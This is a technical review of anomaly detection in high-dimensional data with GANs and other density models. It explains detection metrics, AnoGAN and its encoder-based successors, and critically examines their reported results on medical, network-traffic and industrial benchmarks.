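# Anomaly detection in high-dimensional data with generative adversarial networks and other density models

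## The task and the models used for it

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that do not belong with the rest: a cracked part on a production line, a forged card payment, a brain scan with a tumour among scans of healthy people. Engineers usually have plenty of ordinary examples and few or none of the thing they want to catch, so most detectors learn from the ordinary examples alone. Those examples are the normal data. ("Normal" always means ordinary here; the bell-shaped distribution is the Gaussian.)

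After training, the detector gives each new input an anomaly score, which rises as the input departs from the normal data, and flags inputs that score above a chosen threshold. Strictly, an anomaly is an input that does not come from the process that produced the normal data. Machine-learning researchers often call the same task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and usually evaluate it by training a model on one dataset and testing it on inputs from another.

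Training a classifier to separate normal data from collected anomalies rarely works, and *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the main reasons. Anomalies are scarce, and many are unknown until they happen, as with a new kind of fraud or network intrusion. They also differ from one another. In surveillance video, a robbery, a burglary and a traffic accident look very different, so a classifier trained on two of them won't necessarily detect the third. Known anomalies do help when they are available, as *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges, but anything that isn't normal counts as an anomaly, so no sample can cover every kind.

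Ruff and colleagues define the one-sided version of the task using probability. Suppose the normal data have a density $p(x)$, which is high where such data are common and low where they are rare. The detector uses $-\log p(x)$ as the anomaly score and flags every $x$ whose density is at or below a threshold, $p(x) \le \tau$. This only makes sense if most normal data lie in a region that is small compared with the whole space, which is called the "concentration assumption". A one-dimensional Gaussian satisfies it, since about 95% of its probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. A detector that flags everything outside that interval also flags about 5% of the normal inputs.

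The proposal to reject low-density inputs goes back to Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop wanted a check on neural networks in routine industrial use, whose outputs might become unreliable on data unlike their training data. He applied a one-sided threshold to the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the density that a trained model assigns to an input, and tested it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. The method worked, though *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) raises the possibility that it worked by luck, or because the model used only a few features. Roberts and Tarassenko took a similar approach in 1994 in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitting a mixture of Gaussians to "normal" states in medical recordings and using a novelty threshold to detect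 epileptic seizures.

Low density is only a proxy for being an anomaly. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a dog among pictures of cats is an anomaly and a cat of a rare breed is only an outlier, yet a density model may give both the same score. Calculating the probability that $x$ is an anomaly also requires the density of the anomalies, which is unknown. Ranking inputs by $p(x)$ alone is optimal if anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space, which several classical detectors implicitly assume. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that without some such assumption, $p(x)$ gives no information about the ratio of the two densities, on which the decision depends.

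### Two measures of a detector

Researchers mostly report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies, so lower is better.

In a small example, five normal inputs have scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five anomalies have scores 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The anomaly has the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of one anomaly and one normal input, so AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. The exceptions are the anomalies at 5 and 6 paired with the normal input at 7. Catching at least 95% of five anomalies means catching all five, so the threshold must be just below 5. It then also flags one of the five normal inputs, the one at 7, so FPR95 is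 20%.

If the anomaly with a score of 5 scored 0.5 instead, AUROC would drop to 19/25, or 0.76, and FPR95 would rise to 100%, because a threshold low enough to catch that anomaly also flags every normal input. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still miss a few anomalies at any practical threshold.

Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, compute FPR95 the other way round, by letting 95% of normal inputs pass and reporting the percentage of anomalies that also pass. On the first set of scores above, this gives 40% instead of 20%, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Neither measure accounts for how rare anomalies are in practice, which affects the proportion of alarms that are false.

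### Why a classifier's confidence is a poor guide

Many systems that need a detector already contain a classifier, which outputs a probability for the class it picks. Low confidence would make a convenient anomaly score, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this idea in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, labelled Gaussian noise as a digit with an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high for images that contain no digit. Confidence was still useful for ranking, because real digits mostly got even higher values, and the AUROC for digits against noise was 0.90. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, reached an AUROC of 0.95 against photographs of scenes.

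Such results are not guaranteed. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, the most common kind. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. If you multiply an input by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the output for one class exceeds the others by a margin that grows in proportion to the factor, and the softmax function, which turns the outputs into probabilities, pushes that class's probability towards 100%. Under a very mild condition on the weights, this happens in almost every direction.

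Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover images. Hein and colleagues therefore also adjusted noise images to make the classifier as confident as possible. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling photographs from this noise by confidence was 0.035, which means the noise nearly always got higher confidence than the photographs.

Li and colleagues argue that classifiers are poorly suited to detecting anomalies because they are trained only to choose between their own classes. A cat-and-dog classifier may be confident about an aeroplane that shares whatever feature separates cats from dogs. A classifier can also be unsure about an ordinary photograph because it contains several objects that fit different labels. Li and colleagues tested such photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes. Confidence-type scores distinguished them from images of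 unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Using a classifier's internal features does not always help either. With a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a score based on distance between internal features detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, because training had not required the classifier to learn features that separate dogs from cats. A model of the inputs themselves at least does not discard information merely because it is useless for choosing a label.

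### What high dimension changes

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, which is a problem for scoring an input by its distance to the nearest training image. In a square with sides of length 1, the distance between two random points averages 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some pairs are close together and others far apart. In a cube of 3,072 dimensions with the same side length, the average is about 22.6 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so almost all pairs are roughly the same distance apart.

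Distances between photographs vary more than that, because photographs are not random points. A second difficulty remains, because distance adds up differences over all 3,072 numbers without regard to their meaning. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a whole image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 5.5, which is more than the 4.3 it moves when a patch of 5 by 5 pixels is damaged so that each value changes by 0.5. Ruff and colleagues make a similar point about content, noting that a dog can be closer in raw pixels to a cat with similar fur than some cats are to each other.

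High dimension also helps the detector in one way. Setting the 3,072 numbers at random produces coloured static and, in practice, never a photograph. Real images occupy a thin part of the space, near a surface whose intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways the images can vary. *DeepSat* (2015) estimates this dimension at 17 for CIFAR-10, and *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) measures it as far below the number of pixels for every image collection examined, including ImageNet.

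I would be wrong to lean on any single figure, as the spread between methods is enormous.

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight estimators, whose results for MNIST images of the digit 1 ranged from about 8 to 85. For 698 pictures of a sculpted face, the same estimators gave values from 3.5 to 26. The answer should be 3, because the pictures differ only in camera position (two numbers) and lighting (one). Even the highest estimates are much smaller than the number of pixels, which is 784 for a digit and 4,096 for a face picture. An input that lies off the low-dimensional surface containing the training images is therefore suspect even when its plain distance to one of them is short. A generative model is one way to learn where that surface is.

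### The model families

A **generative adversarial network** (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator $g$ turns a code $z$, drawn at random from a Gaussian in a low-dimensional latent space, into a sample $g(z)$. The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that its input is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(g(z)))]$ and the generator to lower it, ideally until the samples are indistinguishable from real data. A GAN produces samples but no usable density, because the samples all lie on a surface with no more dimensions than the latent space, so almost every real input gets a density of zero (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025, *Machine Learning*). A GAN also has no built-in way to find the code for a given input, so the detector AnoGAN has to search for one.

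An **autoencoder** compresses an input to a short code with one network, the encoder, and rebuilds it with another, the decoder. Training minimises the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the input and its rebuilt version. The autoencoder outputs a reconstruction but no probability. If the code is too long and the networks are too flexible, it can learn to copy any input, including anomalies.

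In a **variational autoencoder** (VAE) the encoder outputs a distribution over codes, $q(z|x)$, and the decoder a distribution over inputs, $p(x|z)$. The exact density of $x$ would require an intractable integral over all codes. Training instead raises a lower bound on it:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes that differ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a Gaussian. A VAE therefore gives both a reconstruction and a bound on the density, though the bound may be far from the true value.

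An **autoregressive model** predicts each number in an input from the numbers before it. The product of these predictions, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i|x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$, is the exact density the model assigns to the input. Sampling is slow because the model has to produce the 3,072 numbers of a small image one at a time.

A **normalizing flow** is an invertible network $f$ that maps data to Gaussian noise of the same dimension. Its density is exact too:

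$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log-density of the resulting noise, and the second corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. "Exact" refers to the model's own density, which may fit the normal data poorly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found flows that gave higher density to unfamiliar images than to the training images.

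A **diffusion model** learns to remove Gaussian noise from data at many noise levels, and generates a sample by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. **Flow matching** trains a network to predict a velocity. In its simplest form, the network is given a point $(1-t)\epsilon + tx$ on the line between a noise vector $\epsilon$ and a data point $x$, and is trained to predict the velocity $x - \epsilon$ there. Following the predicted velocities from noise produces a new sample. Both kinds of model define a differential equation that links each input to a noise vector, and adding up the expansion and contraction along the path gives a log-density. Duarte and colleagues call this computation exact, which is true mathematically. In practice the value is approximate, because a computer follows the path in finite steps and, in high dimension, usually estimates the expansion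 by random sampling.

*HCFM* (2026) lists drawbacks of three model families. GAN training is unstable and subject to mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the data. Normalizing flows require restricted architectures, and diffusion models require repeated denoising passes.

The newer families also allow scores that don't involve density. For diffusion models, *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) mentions reconstruction errors, denoising trajectories and estimates of how much noise an input needs before it fits the learned distribution. With flow matching, *Flow Mismatching* (Chen, 2026) measures how far the predicted velocity departs from the straight direction towards the test image, and *Flownomaly* (2026) describes a detector that recovers a normal counterpart of the input and scores the difference.

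| Family | Density for a given input | Anomaly scores it supports |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | None | Distance to the closest sample; discriminator output or features |
| Autoencoder | None | Reconstruction error |
| Variational autoencoder | Lower bound | Reconstruction error; negative of the bound |
| Autoregressive model | Exact | Negative log-likelihood |
| Normalizing flow | Exact | Negative log-likelihood; log-density of the latent code |
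| Diffusion model | Approximate | Reconstruction error after adding and removing noise; denoising trajectory; estimated noise level; approximate negative log-likelihood |
| Flow matching | Approximate | Velocity mismatch; difference from a recovered normal counterpart; approximate negative log-likelihood |

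## Scoring an input by the closest sample a GAN can produce

If training goes well, a GAN trained only on normal data can produce only samples that resemble normal data. The difference between a new input and the closest sample the generator can produce therefore suggests how anomalous the input is. For example, a generator trained on images of healthy retinas should be able to closely match a new healthy image but not one with fluid in the retina, and the mismatch should also show where the fluid is.

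### The training objective

The discriminator tries to raise the GAN objective and the generator tries to lower it. A short calculation shows where this contest should end. Let $p$ be the distribution of the normal data and $p_g$ that of the generator's samples. Each point $x$ contributes $p(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))$ to the objective. The discriminator does best by maximising this contribution, and setting the derivative to zero gives

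$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If real inputs are three times as common as generated ones around some point, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 there, and the generator can improve by producing more samples near that point. The generator can't improve further once $p_g = p$, because the best discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere and does no better than chance.

In practice, training the networks in small alternating steps doesn't guarantee that they reach this optimum. Even if they do, a detector still needs a way to find the code for an input.

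### How AnoGAN searches for a code

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, found the code by brute force. Their AnoGAN, the first anomaly detector based on a GAN, trains an ordinary GAN on normal images and then freezes both networks. For each new image $x$ it does the following:

1. Draw a random code $z$ from the latent space. (AnoGAN uses a uniform distribution here, not a Gaussian.)
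2. Generate the image $g(z)$.
3. Compute the residual loss, $\sum |x - g(z)|$, which adds up the absolute differences over all pixels.
4. Feed both images to the discriminator, read the activations $f$ of one of its intermediate layers, and compute the feature-matching loss, $\sum |f(x) - f(g(z))|$.
5. Add the two losses with weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, work out how the total changes with $z$, and move $z$ a little in the direction that lowers it. Only the code changes.
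6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the code has moved 500 times.

The loss at the end of the search is the anomaly score:

$$A(x) = (1 - \lambda)\,R(x) + \lambda\,D_f(x)$$

$R(x)$ is the final residual loss and $D_f(x)$ is the final feature-matching loss. Schlegl and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 after earlier experiments on a set of face images. The pixel-by-pixel difference $|x - g(z)|$ also shows where the anomaly lies.

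The feature term replaced a simpler term from work on filling in missing parts of images, which used the discriminator only to check whether $g(z)$ looked real. An image can look real without resembling $x$, so the feature term uses the discriminator to extract features and compares its activations for $g(z)$ and $x$.

### A generator small enough to check by hand

Suppose the generator is $g(z) = (z, z)$, where $z$ is a number between −1 and 1. Its samples fill the line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Without the feature term, the score of a point $(x_1, x_2)$ is the smallest value of $|x_1 - z| + |x_2 - z|$ that the search can find.

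For the point (0.5, 0.5), a search that starts at $z = -0.8$ has an initial residual of 1.3 + 1.3 = 2.6. The residual shrinks as $z$ grows, so the search moves right until it reaches $z = 0.5$, where the residual is 0.

The point (0.5, −0.5) is off the line. Every code between −0.5 and 0.5 gives a residual of 1, and every other code gives more, so the point's score is 1. Neither coordinate is unusual by itself, so a detector that checked each one separately would miss the anomaly.

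For (3, 3), the best code within the limits is $z = 1$, which leaves a residual of 2 + 2 = 4. That score seems sensible for the point furthest from the samples, but it depends entirely on the limits. If the search can go beyond 1, it reaches $z = 3$, which matches the point exactly and gives it a score of 0. The score of (0.5, −0.5) stays at 1 because no value of $z$ gives a smaller residual.

Schlegl and colleagues draw the starting code from a bounded uniform distribution but describe no step that keeps the code within those bounds during the search. A real generator is nonlinear, and its output for codes far outside the training range is hard to predict. It might be nonsense or happen to resemble an anomaly. Clipping the code to the training range removes this risk. For Gaussian codes, which have no hard limits, penalizing codes far from the origin has a similar effect.

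The example also shows how this score differs from a density. Suppose normal points cluster around (0, 0) and only rarely occur near (0.9, 0.9). Both places score 0, because the score depends on whether the generator can produce a point, not on how often it does. This is an advantage for the cat of a rare breed if the generator has learned the breed, because a density model may rank that cat with the dog.

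### The retina experiment

Schlegl and colleagues tested AnoGAN on optical coherence tomography, which produces cross-sectional images of the retina. They cut one million patches of 64 by 64 pixels from 270 scans of healthy subjects, chosen because the scans contained no fluid. The 8,192 test patches came from ten other healthy cases and ten cases with retinal fluid. A patch counted as anomalous if experts had marked any of its pixels as fluid.

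AnoGAN reached an AUROC of 0.89. Its discriminator's raw output, used without the search, reached 0.72. An adversarial autoencoder, which replaces the generator with an encoder and a decoder but keeps a discriminator, reached 0.73 with the same scoring formula as AnoGAN. The autoencoder tended to adapt to the anomalous images and reproduce them too.

At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, AnoGAN caught 73% of the fluid patches and flagged 11% of the others. Some of those false alarms may have been real anomalies. The model also picked out hyperreflective foci, small bright lesions that nobody had annotated, and Schlegl and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not count such detections as correct. The 8,192 patches came from only 20 cases, and patches from the same eye have a lot in common, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent patches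 would be.

Most of the performance came from the residual term. When Schlegl and colleagues replaced their feature-matching loss with the older loss based on whether an image looks real, the AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.88, which they attributed to the strength of the residual. Berg, Ahlberg and Felsberg (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data*, likewise saw no benefit from adding a discriminator term to the score of their GAN detector. AnoGAN is therefore mainly a pixel comparison, but it works much better than comparing $x$ with the nearest training image because the generator can produce a match that was never in the training set. As with any pixel distance, the score can still change more with a slight shift in brightness than with a small lesion.

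The search itself is the other weak point. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores* (2023) reports that it takes 5 to 30 seconds per input on an ordinary processor. Berg and colleagues add that the search can get stuck at a code that no small step improves, even though a much better code exists elsewhere. A normal image then gets a high score by chance. Starting the search from several codes reduces this risk but takes several times as much computation.

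### Replacing the search with an encoder

All the main successors to AnoGAN train an encoder $E$ that maps an input $x$ to a code in a single pass. They use $g(E(x))$ as an estimate of the closest sample. They differ in when they train the encoder and in what they compare to score the input.

**f-AnoGAN** keeps the two stages apart. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2019), in *f-AnoGAN*, first train a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. The gap between its average output on real and on generated images estimates a distance between the two distributions, which gives the generator a steadier signal to follow. They then freeze the GAN and train the encoder on normal images. *AutoQC-Bench*, a benchmark for quality control in microscopy, gives the quantity that the encoder minimises on average:

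$$\frac{1}{n}\|x - g(E(x))\|^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n_d}\|f(x) - f(g(E(x)))\|^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels, $n_d$ is the number of discriminator features, and $\kappa$ is a weight. The anomaly score is the same expression computed for a single test image. It combines the same two terms as AnoGAN's score, but divides them by $n$ and $n_d$ respectively, so their balance no longer depends on the number of pixels and features.

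**EGBAD** trains everything at once. Zenati, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection*, build on the bidirectional GAN, or BiGAN, whose discriminator looks at pairs. One kind of pair is a real input with the code that the encoder gives it. The other is a random code with the sample that the generator makes from it:

$$\min_{g,E} \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x, E(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(g(z), z))]$$

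Fooling this discriminator takes more than realistic images. The codes must fit as well, so a real input has to get a code from which the generator could have made it. At the optimum, the encoder inverts the generator, even though the objective never compares $x$ with $g(E(x))$ directly. The score follows AnoGAN's recipe:

$$A(x) = \alpha\,\|x - g(E(x))\|_1 + (1 - \alpha)\,\|f(x, E(x)) - f(g(E(x)), E(x))\|_1$$

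with $\alpha = 0.9$. (The notation $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of absolute values.) Zenati and colleagues also tried $-\log D(x, E(x))$ as the second term, which did worse on handwritten digits but better on network traffic. A batch of digits took AnoGAN 6.7 seconds and EGBAD 8 milliseconds. Across their tests the speed-up ranged from about 660 to 950 times, and EGBAD also detected unfamiliar digits better than AnoGAN did.

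**ALAD** tries to make the reconstructions more faithful. BiGAN training often stops short of the optimum, and $g(E(x))$ may then look quite unlike $x$ even when $x$ is normal. Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, therefore use three discriminators:

- $D_{xz}$ compares pairs of inputs and codes, as in a BiGAN.
- $D_{xx}$ tries to tell an input paired with itself, $(x, x)$, from the input paired with its reconstruction, $(x, g(E(x)))$.
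- $D_{zz}$ does the same for codes, with $(z, z)$ and $(z, E(g(z)))$.

The last two push the model towards cycle consistency, which means that encoding and then decoding should return the original, and so should decoding and then encoding. The score uses $f_{xx}$, the features in the last hidden layer of $D_{xx}$:

$$A(x) = \|f_{xx}(x, x) - f_{xx}(x, g(E(x)))\|_1$$

ALAD was 30 times faster than AnoGAN on a small set of heart recordings and about 1,000 times faster on images, where a batch of 32 took 10.5 milliseconds instead of 10.5 seconds. At those rates, 100,000 images would take ALAD about half a minute and AnoGAN about nine hours.

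**GANomaly** moves the comparison into the latent space. In the design of Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018), in *GANomaly*, an encoder $E_1$ compresses the input to a code, a decoder rebuilds the image $\hat{x}$ from it, and a second encoder $E_2$ compresses the rebuilt image again. The score is the distance between the two codes:

$$A(x) = \|E_1(x) - E_2(\hat{x})\|_1$$

GANomaly uses baggage screening as an example. The code of the input $x$ may still carry traces of a gun, but the decoder has only rebuilt harmless luggage and should leave the gun out of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so the code of $\hat{x}$ lacks those traces. The training loss combines the distance between the two codes, a feature-matching loss from a discriminator, and the pixel difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, which gets 50 times the weight of either other term. Despite its name, GANomaly is an autoencoder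 trained with the help of a discriminator, since it never uses a random code.

On a government collection of X-ray images with expertly concealed firearms, GANomaly reached an AUROC of 0.882, against 0.712 for EGBAD and 0.703 for AnoGAN. It did worse on a university collection of baggage patches, scoring 0.747 on guns, 0.662 on gun parts and 0.520 on knives, for which AnoGAN scored 0.599. Akcay and colleagues give GANomaly's overall score as 0.643 in their results but 0.666 in the text. The first figure is the unweighted average of the three classes. Knives make up more than half of the threat patches, so weighting each class by its number of patches gives about 0.62. GANomaly was also the fastest, taking under 3 milliseconds, compared with about 9 for EGBAD and 7,100 for AnoGAN.

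Comparing codes can catch an anomaly that comparing pixels would miss. When Akcay and colleagues left the digit 2 out of the training data, the decoder could still draw it, but the two codes differed enough to reveal the anomaly. Codes and images can also disagree in unhelpful ways. *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues, 2019) points out that an input may get a high score in the latent space even though its reconstruction is nearly perfect, or a low score even though its reconstruction is poor.

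An encoder's guess is less exact than the result of a long search, but refining it doesn't necessarily improve detection. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores* tested this by starting a search from the encoder's code. The reconstructions often improved considerably, but detection was no better and frequently got slightly worse. The reconstructions of anomalies had improved too, so the closer fit didn't widen the gap between normal inputs and anomalies that detection depends on.

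### How well the detection results hold up

The speed gains are large and several groups have measured them. The claims about better detection are much shakier.

KDD99, a standard test for these detectors, is a collection of network connections that includes many attacks. The commonly used portion has about 494,000 records, and more of them are attacks than ordinary traffic. EGBAD and ALAD therefore both train on attacks and treat ordinary traffic as the anomaly. They then flag the 20% of inputs with the highest scores, to match the share of ordinary traffic in the data.

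Papers usually report results on KDD99 as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies) and recall (the share of anomalies that the detector flags). EGBAD scored 0.937, the same as DAGMM, an earlier detector that combines an autoencoder with a mixture of Gaussians. ALAD scored 0.950. Isolation Forest, a classical method that separates points by random splits without a neural network, scored 0.929.

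These numbers show that a model of attacks can be used to detect ordinary traffic. A network operator needs a model of ordinary traffic that can detect attacks it wasn't trained on, and doesn't know in advance what share of the traffic to flag. I think a high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method would work for intrusion detection.

One of the baseline figures is also wrong. In the EGBAD paper, Zenati and colleagues report a precision of 0.879, a recall of 0.830 and an F1 of 0.887 for AnoGAN, and the ALAD paper repeats all three. An F1 score always lies between precision and recall, but this one is higher than both, and averaging over repeated runs cannot explain the discrepancy. With that precision and recall, the F1 should be about 0.85 at most, which makes AnoGAN a weaker baseline than the printed figure suggests.

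ALAD performs poorly on images and improves only slightly on older methods. Zenati and colleagues treated one class at a time as normal and the other nine as anomalies. ALAD's average AUROC was 0.607 on CIFAR-10, the same as that of a competing method that isn't a GAN, and 0.575 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

In one failure, a model that had learned only the digit 3 could also rebuild a 2 or a 5 fairly well, because the shapes are similar. In another, a model of cars turned trucks into car-like images that were still close to the originals. ALAD's feature-based score did not help much here, since a plain sum of pixel differences gave almost the same AUROC on both image collections.

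#### A re-implementation with a surprise

Di Mattia and colleagues rebuilt EGBAD and GANomaly in a single software framework to compare them fairly. The published EGBAD code had a known error in which the encoder's first layer lacked an activation function, the nonlinear step that normally follows each layer. EGBAD performed much better with this error than when they corrected it.

The missing function is not the only possible explanation for the better results, because the two rounds of experiments also differed in how testing worked. In the first round, Di Mattia and colleagues tested the models during training, to select the best one, and again afterwards. In the second, they tested only during selection, so the reported score came from the same evaluation used to pick the best model, which tends to inflate a method's score.

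They also reported the best result from several configurations and left out the variation between random starts. The comparison omits AnoGAN because 500 steps per image would have taken too long. On KDD99, EGBAD got an F1 of 0.949 and GANomaly 0.836, even though GANomaly was newer and its developers had presented it as better on images. An architecture's reputation may owe much to training details and the choice of dataset.

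#### Industrial images

MVTec AD is a more realistic test. It contains over 5,000 high-resolution photographs of ten kinds of object, such as screws and zippers, and five textures, such as carpet and leather. Models train on flawless examples and have to find real defects.

Carrara, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *Combining GANs and AutoEncoders for Efficient Anomaly Detection*, found a specific reason why EGBAD does badly on such images. Its reconstructions often come out slightly rotated. To a person, the rebuilt object looks fine, but a pixel comparison finds a difference along every edge, and a flawless part gets a high score. Their own model, CBiGAN, adds a consistency loss to BiGAN training:

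$$\mathcal{L}_C = \|x - g(E(x))\|_1 + \|z - E(g(z))\|_1$$

This loss has the same purpose as ALAD's extra discriminators but measures the mismatch directly. It gets a small weight, typically 0.0001, because it sums over so many numbers. The anomaly score has the same form as AnoGAN's, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the encoder in place of the search. The improvement was sometimes large, with the AUROC on images of a metal grid rising from 0.54 to 0.99. On zippers, the AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.53. Carrara and colleagues suspect this is because the dents are small compared with the normal variation along the zipper's border.

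The averages from their comparison put the GANs in context:

| Detector | Textures | Objects | All 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGBAD | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GANomaly | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| CBiGAN | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| ITAE | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

CBiGAN was only slightly ahead of a plain autoencoder, which needs no discriminator and is far easier to train. ITAE, the overall leader, is an autoencoder that learns to undo transformations of its input. Carrara and colleagues declined to discuss its results because of problems reproducing them, so its lead may be unreliable. For AnoGAN, their paper reports only a different measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of normal and defective images that a detector classifies correctly. AnoGAN's average score was 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

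These are results from 2020. Detectors that model learned features instead of pixels have since left all five far behind.

### Unstable training and missing variants

A GAN has no single loss that falls steadily as the model improves. Each network's progress makes the other's task harder, and the pair may oscillate or settle short of the optimum. Two training runs of a detector on the same data can therefore give noticeably different results. Over ten runs on KDD99, EGBAD's F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.044, or 0.069 with the feature-matching score. These deviations are larger than most of the gaps between competing methods.

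ALAD includes two measures against this: the discriminator for codes, $D_{zz}$, and spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer of a network can amplify its input. Zenati and colleagues tested the model with and without them. On KDD99, adding them made training more repeatable but did not improve detection. The standard deviation of the F1 score fell from 0.007 to 0.002, while the average went from 0.955 to 0.950. On SVHN, adding them raised the AUROC from 0.519 to 0.575.

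Mode collapse is a more serious problem, because it can go unnoticed when the samples the generator does produce are convincing. A few missing variants may not matter to someone who only wants realistic pictures, but a detector that scores inputs by their closest sample will flag every normal input of a kind the generator fails to produce. Berg and colleagues give mode collapse as the reason for f-AnoGAN's switch to a Wasserstein GAN.

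Suppose that normal points still cover the whole diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), but the toy generator has learned only the lower half, from (−1, −1) to (0, 0). The closest sample to the normal point (0.5, 0.5) is now (0, 0), which gives a residual of 1, the same as for the anomaly (0.5, −0.5). The normal point (0.8, 0.8) has a residual of 1.6, so it ranks as more anomalous than the anomaly. A longer search or a better encoder would not help, because no code produces the missing samples.

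AUROC can hide a generator's failure to produce some variant of the normal data. If the missing variant makes up 2% of the normal data, AUROC drops by at most 0.02, which is easy to overlook. Yet every input of that variant may trigger a false alarm, and if the variant is a particular product line or group of patients, these false alarms all affect that one line or group. Checking the scores of held-out normal data separately for each known subgroup would reveal the problem.

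Few researchers seem to check the quality of what their GANs generate. *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection* (Sabuhi, Bezemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 128 papers and found that only 21% did so. Even realistic samples would not rule out mode collapse, because a collapsed generator can produce excellent images of the variants it has learned.

Too little training data is also a problem. Berg and colleagues trained f-AnoGAN on the 5,000 car pictures in CIFAR-10 and could not get it to generate good images. Training for ten times as long did not improve detection. Schlegl and colleagues trained the original AnoGAN on a million patches, all of similar tissue that had been flattened and aligned in preprocessing. These patches are a much easier distribution to cover than photographs of cars from every angle.

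### Where GAN detectors are still in use

Medicine was the most common application in the review by Sabuhi and colleagues, with 19% of the papers, ahead of surveillance with 15% and intrusion detection with 13%. It is still the field where these detectors are easiest to find. Healthy scans are plentiful, images of one organ vary within limits, and doctors can use a map of the suspicious region even when the score alone would not convince them.

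*Functional Localization Enforced Deep* (2025) describes a detector based on GANomaly that works alongside a disease classifier. Its AUROC of 0.76 is modest, but the reconstruction partly explains each alarm. *Prediction of cardiovascular events after carotid endarterectomy using pathological images* applies f-AnoGAN to tissue from patients who had surgery on a neck artery, and uses the anomaly score as one input to a forecast of later heart attacks and strokes. Reviews of retinal imaging and of electrical recordings from the heart and brain still cover GAN detectors. Outside medicine, *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023) tried GANomaly on road images.

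Newer work often uses GANs as a point of comparison. *AutoQC-Bench*, for example, proposes a diffusion model for finding faulty microscope images and compares it with alternatives including f-AnoGAN. *From Pixel Understanding to Semantic Insight*, a 2026 review of detection with sensor data, presents AnoGAN, f-AnoGAN and GANomaly as examples from an earlier phase of the field.

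## Using the discriminator as the detector

The discriminator outputs the probability that its input is real, so a good one should give an anomaly a low probability. The anomaly score would then be $1 - D(x)$, computed in one pass, which seems to make it unnecessary to search for the closest generated sample or train an encoder to predict it.

The problem is that the discriminator is trained on normal data and the generator's samples, neither of which contains anomalies.

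### What the best discriminator outputs

The optimal discriminator from the previous section, $D^*(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + p_g(x))$, depends only on the ratio of the two densities. A perfect generator makes the densities equal, so the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every normal input, whether typical or rare.

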